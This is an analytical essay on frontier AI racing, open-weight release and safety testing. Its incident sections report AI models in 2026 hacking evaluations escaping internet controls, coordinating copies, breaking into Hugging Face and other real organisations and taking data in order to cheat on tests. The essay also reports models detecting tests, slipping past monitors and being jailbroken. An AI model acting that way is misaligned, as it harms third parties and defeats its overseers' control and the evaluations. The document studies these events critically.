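A firm could follow all these steps and still make the world more dangerous by building the model at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addresses this objection in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He writes that the method is simple, because powerful AI emerges from the right data and enough computing power. If one company holds back, its rivals will build it almost as quickly. Even if companies in every democratic country stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to make them stop. A cautious firm that stayed out would therefore leave the work to less cautious ones.

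Once at the frontier, such a firm can study problems that appear only in the most capable models. Amodei cites Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers then altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it behaved worse. Outsiders could not have run this experiment on a closed model without the developer's help.

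A cautious firm can also influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic trains its models on a written set of principles, and other companies have adopted parts of this method. The company publishes long reports on each model's risks, and it supported laws in California and New York that make other frontier developers disclose their safety practices too.

Amodei wants democratic countries to keep advanced chips from authoritarian ones. He thinks this would give the democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. Companies within the democracies would still be racing one another, so he wants a common legal framework to restrain them.

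By June Amodei had concluded that disclosure was not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. This is a large change from relying on careful firms to set a good example, and it follows from his earlier remark that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best behave well.

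The argument rests on the claim that others will build advanced AI anyway, but this claim also creates a problem for it. A cautious firm does little harm by taking part if its rivals are only slightly behind, but then it has very little time to be careful before they catch up. A firm that is far ahead has that time, but it is probably bringing dangerous AI closer. Amodei partly avoids this problem because the lead he has in mind belongs to democratic countries, not to Anthropic. His plan then depends on chip controls and regulation, and he admits that American policymakers have largely rejected both.

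Every firm in the race can also make the same claim about the others, and the claim is true for all of them only because none will stop. Amodei objected to stopping because nobody could enforce it, but that objection would not apply to an enforceable agreement. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios.

Frontier firms also do not always use their influence to raise standards. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards governments did not yet require, including a policy for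 reporting serious incidents.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use game theory to ask how much safety competing teams would give up in order to win. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities matter:

- *Skill*, *c*, is a team's ability to build AI. Each team gets a random skill between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely.
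- *Safety*, *s*, runs from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Each team chooses its own.
- *Enmity*, *e*, is how much a team dislikes losing. At 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, and risk-taking does when *μ* is small.

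Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, and that every team chooses the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, as opposed to losing to an equally safe rival, is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when:

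*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, teams take complete precautions. Each additional team makes every team less careful, because a team that will probably lose gives up less by taking a risk.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's skill. Only the best two teams matter, and the gap in skill between them is *Δ*. The second team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than *Δ*. It can expect a payoff of about *s* − *Δ* if it does this, where *s* is the leader's safety level, and *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead by choosing *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which makes the two payoffs equal. At the highest enmity (*e* = 1), the leader takes half of all possible precautions if the gap is 0.5, but only a tenth if it is 0.1.

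In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own skill, and weak teams take more risks than strong ones. The table shows the probability of disaster in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas, when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's skill | 41.7% | 67.2% |

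Halving enmity reduces the five-team risks to 20%, 44.4% and 45.2%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge.

More competitors or more knowledge can sometimes reduce the risk. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can help, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When skill and enmity both matter little, teams that know everyone's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own.

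In the model, one team wins, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and every precaution slows a team down. The teams choose once, all dislike one another equally, and face no laws. Several of these assumptions don't hold today. A few firms have AI systems of similar ability, any of which could cause a serious accident, and some safety work makes a product more useful. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the pressure they illustrate doesn't depend on their exact values.

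The model supports part of Amodei's argument, since a leader whose gap is at least as large as *e* can take complete precautions. In the model, even a careful newcomer could also do harm by catching up with the leader, which leaves the leader less room for caution. The average gap between the best two teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so with *μ* at 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. However, the teams in the model all want the same things, so it cannot test Anthropic's argument, which depends on one team caring more about safety than the others or persuading them to care more.

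AI firms in 2026 know a lot about one another's progress, because they publish benchmark results with each release and independent testers rank their AI systems. Their situation resembles the most dangerous row of the table. The dangerous knowledge in the model is about skill, so this isn't an argument against disclosing accidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Copies that should have worked separately exchanged messages and divided up the work. They gained access to parts of OpenAI's research systems, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road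 ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model the company never intended to release.

The models were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that the copies discussed with one another during the break-in. Many copies already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that it would not be enough. The break-in did not improve their scores.

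OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related failure in early July did not realise how serious it was. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found suspicious activity. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, about a week after the models broke in, and on 21 July the company admitted that its models were responsible.

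Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control them, published their own investigation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It had locked away the model's weights and paused some frontier training for two weeks, and it held back one large training run until 28 August.

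OpenAI's pause is some evidence that a leading firm can slow down without losing its position. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was holding back some further work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI released Astra and said that it surpassed Anthropic's best models. But the delay was short, and the racing model would predict Anthropic's decision not to join it.

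### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

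In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used what it obtained from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and took several hundred rows of its data. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

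Anthropic initially described these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped by itself. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this account. Claude had repeatedly ignored good evidence that its surroundings were real, and Anthropic said it should not have relied on the models' statements about what they believed. When Anthropic reran the research model from earlier points in the same episode, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

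The September assessment added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. It occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It emphasised that the models had kept to the task they were given, had not worked together and had not hidden what they did. It considered the behaviour seen in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use.

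Testing before release has a mixed record. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model. Three months later it described Mythos 5 as an outlier for this kind of recklessness and acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would also have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as having no real stakes.

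Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its public safeguards and the Hugging Face break-in. Those safeguards were off because the firms were measuring what the models could do. In a simulated version of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models always correctly stated first that they were in a simulation, so nobody can be sure how they would act in a real case.

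Tests by outsiders raised similar concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests, most by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a faulty setup cannot fully explain the actions.

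The firms deserve credit for publishing evidence against themselves. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the affected organisations might never have known. But disclosure comes after the harm and reveals only what a firm has looked for and found. A routine timed to a model's release also does little about harm the model causes before then. OpenAI has since begun requiring models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them, according to its safety overview for Astra.

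### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September OpenAI went further and dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to what it was authorised to do.

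A firm under strong commercial pressure tested a finished product, disliked the results and did not sell it, which is the best evidence so far that the approach can work as intended. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is less reassuring about the technology. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model yet, but the next version failed its tests, so better behaviour in one model does not guarantee it in the next. Shelving GPT-6.1 also protected the public only from using it, since the model had already been trained. If its tests had missed the problem, as Anthropic's missed the recklessness of Mythos 5, OpenAI would have released it.

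### Doubts among the staff

Some of the strongest criticism comes from people who build the models. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Axios also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

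These are personal judgements, and a figure such as 10% is not a measurement. The judgements still weaken the argument for taking part, which relies on careful people inside the firms to notice danger and act on it. Several of those people now think the race leaves them too little time.

This approach also relies on staff being free to raise concerns. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gave both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" involving sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told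 the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job.

The published accounts don't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to protect information about dangerous models, even from well-meaning employees. But OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR for an independent review of their worst incidents, and such a review is less useful if employees are afraid to speak openly to the reviewers. The three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had already discouraged disagreement about safety.

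Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their firms' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both firms had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

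Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would reduce misuse by outsiders, but the firms would still be running their most capable systems, and customers and independent researchers could not examine them. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since no one outside OpenAI had ever had access to the model mainly responsible.

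## Open release: the arguments and the evidence on risk

Advocates of open release argue instead that people outside the two companies might have found the faults behind these incidents sooner if they had been able to examine the models' weights. OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face about a week late, and Anthropic overlooked one of its own incidents for months.

Three texts contain most of the safety case for openness. Jeremy Howard objected to a proposal to license frontier models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Ben Brooks argued that governments should allow open release unless they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The third is the open-weights letter of 24 July 2026, which Microsoft and 24 other organisations signed at first and which had 235 signatories by early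 August. Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia and Dell, for example, sell the hardware to run them. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models.

### Four claims about safety

One argument for open release is that outsiders find faults the developer has missed. The signatories compare models to open-source software, which any programmer can inspect. Howard cites the computer security rule that hiding how a system works is a poor way to protect it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that auditors and journalists can examine a model more deeply if they have its weights. But someone still has to examine it, and weights reveal little about the training data or how people use the model.

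*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests that outsiders help most with complicated problems, such as an ability that nobody discovers until months after release. For simpler bugs, a company can pay people to report what they find. The paper also describes a case that supports both sides. Researchers used two open-weight models to develop a way around safeguards, and it also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their work alerted the companies to a weakness but also made it public.

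Advocates also argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Their best example comes from Hugging Face. When the company investigated the July break-in, its questions set off the closed models' security filters, so it used an open model instead, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents this as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier.

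This case is certainly evidence that crude filters can block a legitimate user in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that the weights had to be public, since a developer could have given the investigators a less restricted closed model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, who have this kind of access, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But vetting takes time, a company under attack may have only hours, and many small organisations will never be approved.

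The signatories also describe closed models as single points of failure. If most organisations depend on three or four models, a theft, a hidden flaw or a shutdown at one company affects a large share of those organisations. When the government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers lost access to both at once, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running.

Kapoor and colleagues compare dependence on one model to dependence on a few chipmakers, which is why the Meltdown and Spectre chip flaws put so many computers at risk. They expect open models to reduce this risk because users adapt them in different ways. That may be too hopeful, because Brooks counted 160,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and a flaw in the original could survive in many of them. Openness protects customers better against a supplier that fails or cuts them off than against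 a flaw that all the copies share.

The least controversial claim is that safety researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers retire old models, which stops other people from repeating experiments, and that these developers' filters can make some research impossible. Howard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic justify building frontier models on the same grounds, arguing that nobody can understand the risks without access to the best systems. Seger and colleagues reply that a developer can give weights privately to selected researchers and auditors. Because a company might then choose its own investigators, they want someone independent to select them.

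Howard objected more broadly to controlling models at all. He compared them to pens and computers, which no maker can guarantee against misuse, and wanted the law to regulate the use of AI but not its development. He wrote that developing a model could not be harmful because models cause harm only in use. The break-ins of 2026 count against this, since they happened while companies were still testing their models. Howard also believed that society had plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. Few people working on frontier models would accept that forecast today.

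### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a statement from Anthropic. He agreed with much of it, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good", and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Some American officials were reportedly considering barring companies from using Chinese models. Amodei argued that this would do nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

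He called instead for mandatory testing before release, covering hacking, biology and alignment. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups. The testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thinks it might, since biological weapons threaten China too.

Amodei read the letter as making two claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he rejected both. The signatories had been a little more careful, writing that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. But their only evidence was the comparison with open-source software, so his request for tests is reasonable.

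Brooks would also accept tests by outsiders before release, if they proved necessary. He and Amodei differ about what should happen when the results are worrying but uncertain. Brooks thinks a restriction needs strong evidence, and he relies on protections outside the model, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. Amodei's proposals from June would let the government block a model that failed its tests. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason for caution when the evidence is unclear. Brooks's best reply is that unclear rules also do damage, because developers who cannot tell what standard they must meet may stop publishing capable models.

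On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Amodei's statement ambiguous, because Amodei praised only models without dangerous capabilities while the industry expected open models to become capable of dangerous hacking within a year. If no safeguard survives publication, every sufficiently dangerous open model will fail a strict test, and mandatory testing will work like a ban on the most capable open models. Amodei hopes new training methods will make open models safer, and mentioned work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on building models in separable parts.

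### Attack, defence and repair

Seger and colleagues use questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to judge whether publishing something will help attackers or defenders more. They ask whether each side would have discovered it anyway, and whether each side can understand and use it. They also ask how many people will work on a defence, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

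For ordinary software, it is usually better to publish a flaw, because attackers would probably have found it themselves and programmers can usually write a patch that removes it completely. Automatic updates then deliver the patch to users.

Seger and colleagues argue that flaws in AI models are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. Developers understand little of how a model works inside, so they may not be able to find the cause of a flaw. Some flaws, such as bias, come from the training data. Others come from the way models work. For example, a model produces its answers partly at random, so a developer can rarely be sure that a bad answer won't recur. Some fixes also require changes in society, which no developer can make alone.

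Even when a fix works, the people most likely to misuse a model may not install it. Users often skip ordinary software updates, even though those updates protect them. A safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, which gives users, and especially criminals, a reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who uses an image generator to make nude art and could no longer do so after updating.

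These arguments are about flaws in the models themselves. The signatories' argument about cyber defence is mostly about using models to find flaws in ordinary software, where patching still works. Seger and colleagues' claims about models and the signatories' claims about browsers and operating systems could therefore both be right.

In ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who set up Meta's team for testing hacking abilities, discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, who have used it to remove many bugs. He also expects governments to train open-weight models into powerful cyber weapons. In July he argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. The software developer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that frontier models can now find and repair flaws faster than people can,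 and that the hard part is getting the repairs installed. How much time defenders have depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this summer that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability.

A quick repair is much less likely in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defending a population takes years even in the best case, for which he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines. Three years earlier, Howard had proposed protecting the places where an attacker would have to act. He conceded that securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

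*Thoughts on open source AI*, an essay its writer endorses only about halfway, proposes that developers of dangerous models follow a custom from cryptography, in which someone who discovers a flaw tells the people affected and gives them time to fix it before publishing. Google allowed 90 days when it found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used method of protecting data. Developers would likewise publish a model's weights only after society had protected itself against whatever the model makes possible, which could take a decade in the case of biology.

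In cryptography the deadline makes people hurry. Without one, the essay concedes, everyone else could delay forever and the model would never come out. One reader also objected that the list of possible new harms is endless, so nobody could show that a model adds none. The essay notes that biologists, unlike computer security experts, tend to discourage open discussion of weaknesses, partly because they are hard to patch.

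### Marginal risk

A model that can help a criminal may still add very little danger, if the criminal could get the same help elsewhere. *Marginal risk* is the amount of risk that a release adds:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. They work through the example of hackers who use an open model to search software for flaws:

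1. Identify the threat. The hackers might be individuals, small groups or teams working for a government, with very different resources.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Hackers already have automated tools for finding flaws. They also have a natural advantage, because they need only one flaw and defenders must deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build several layers of protection so that one failure is not enough.
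4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. A closed model was not clearly safer, since its developer would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a defender's.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Models can improve their tools too, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
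6. State the assumptions. Here, defenders must continue to have better tools and must actually use them, and more capable models must not change the balance dramatically.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, the results had already harmed people, and the models ran on ordinary laptops and phones.

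Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, so those six neither demonstrated an added risk nor ruled one out. Two 2024 experiments in biology did make a proper comparison, and found that language models gave no significant help beyond what people could already find on the internet. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

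Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and they leave out AI takeover.

Marginal risk also depends on the starting point. Suppose 100 attacks a year succeed with existing tools, and a new open model raises the number to 103. The model's marginal risk is three attacks, which may seem acceptable. But the next developer will measure from 103. After ten releases that each add three attacks, the number is 130, even though each increase may have seemed acceptable on its own.

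The risk can also grow after release, because someone may combine an old model with a new tool or find a better way of adapting it. Kapoor and colleagues' method can in principle account for this, but only if assessors correctly guess what new tools and methods will appear.

### Testing for the worst case

OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt at such an assessment in 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed that hostile users would modify the model, so they trained it themselves to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared the results with other open and closed models.

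The modified model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the state of the art by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Brooks noted that OpenAI was willing to release gpt-oss partly because it was behind the company's best closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss.

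This is a better test than asking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests. It still only estimates the worst case, because other people might put in more effort or have better methods later. The biology finding is also a small example of the drifting starting point, since the next developer to make this comparison can count gpt-oss among the existing models.

A different approach is to prevent a model from learning dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training had lasted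 less than a tenth as long. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. So filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by researchers at Anthropic, reported a more modest result the same year. Their filter reduced a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third.

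Filtering suits open release better than most safeguards do because it keeps the knowledge out of the model instead of adding a refusal that users could remove. But O'Brien and colleagues' models were tiny by current standards. Filtering would probably also work less well against hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. According to a recent preprint mentioned in *Media Monitor*, no current method withstands every kind of tampering.

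### GLM-5.3

By the summer of 2026, dangerous open models had become a practical concern. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.

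During the delay, Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners. The company told reporters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best. OpenAI had supported the open-weights letter only weeks earlier.

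Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets people do almost anything with them. Users can remove the safeguards on any released weights, so two weeks of testing could help Z.ai decide whether to release the model but not control how people used it afterwards.

Anthropic published its study of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, and Blanco (2026) collected the main figures in *GLM-5.3*. On ExploitBench, a test that uses known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic in April had thought too dangerous for general release, did so in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

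In a separate test on 100 randomly chosen tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM model, GLM-5.2, never did. This fits an earlier assessment by CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, which found those two models similar at hacking. Anthropic also had an expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

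Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the method, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the model's release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its conclusions need some outside support. CAISI had provided part of that support twelve days earlier, when it published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the American frontier. The figures on safeguards are harder to interpret. The Decoder, a website, pointed out that the simulated tests did not run any code. They measured whether the model would help with an attack, and could not show whether the attack would have succeeded. The comparison with Claude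 also partly reflects the difference between open and closed models, since some kinds of tampering require the weights. The developer jyn thought Anthropic had a financial motive for its warning but was right anyway.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, was less convinced. In April he had written in *Interconnects* that the alarm about an open-weight version of Mythos was misguided. On 6 October he wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people associated with Mythos and that its weights had been public for more than a month, but that there was little public evidence that anything had changed. He suggested that if Mythos itself had leaked, there would have been more incidents but the world would more or less have coped. He also observed that public reports linked most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models.

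Lambert admits that he has a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that a true answer will take years. A month is a short time, and Blanco points out that an attack can happen without anyone tracing it to a particular model. One reason closed models dominate the public reports is that their developers monitor them and publish what they find, while nobody keeps such records for a model running on a criminal's own computer.

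GLM-5.3 changes the assessment that Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024. Compared with GLM-5.2, it added an ability that open models had lacked, so the marginal risk is harder to dismiss. The assumption that defenders have better tools still holds, but their lead is only a few months and helps only those who install patches quickly. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced an attack on an already published flaw for $20.40. Evidence of serious harm is still missing.

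### Waiting for a warning

Alexander thinks it is safe to wait for that evidence. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. His examples are the September 11 attacks, COVID and the break-in at Hugging Face. He considers demanding restrictions in advance difficult and thankless, so he would do it only where the first disaster would come too late to serve as a warning.

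He does not think hacking is such a case. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He is more worried about biological attacks, though he takes some comfort from the fact that the median number of deaths is zero among the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an attack that would have killed one person will first kill two. He expects even that to make a government panic.

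AI takeover is the risk he would act on in advance, because it might come without warning and safety researchers may need years to prepare.

As Alexander concedes, fast progress could skip the small biological attack that he counts on as a warning. A simple model shows how much depends on the interval between AI making attacks slightly more effective and making them enormously so. If attacks that people notice and trace to AI occur at random, and *m* is the number to expect during the interval, the chance of at least one warning is:

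1 − *e*^(−*m*)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Noticed attacks per year | Length of the interval | Expected attacks, *m* | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 years | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 0.25 | 22% |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 | 63% |

The last row represents Alexander's reply that attacks would also become more frequent. This makes a warning much more likely, but even with four times as many attacks there is still a 37% chance of no warning. The interval may well be short. Alexander wrote in August that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Fasano and colleagues reported such a model by the end of September.

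His other reply is that hacking alone would alarm governments enough. The first weeks after the release of GLM-5.3 do not support this, since no attack caused the kind of panic he has in mind. They don't refute it either, because the model may have done little harm so far. But open models may also do a great deal of scattered damage that nobody traces to them, in which case governments would miss the warning.

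A ban that follows a small disaster cannot remove the models people have already downloaded. Alexander's plan can work only if a moderately dangerous model causes that disaster and governments act before anyone publishes a much more dangerous one. New tools could also make the first model more dangerous after the ban.

The break-ins of 2026 also weaken Alexander's contrast between misuse and takeover. They were highly visible failures of control, and they gave governments and companies the kind of early warning he expected only from criminals. The models involved were closed. They were also reckless and made little effort to deceive anyone over the long term, so their behavior is little evidence of what an AI that can hide its plans would do.

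## A pause until safety is shown

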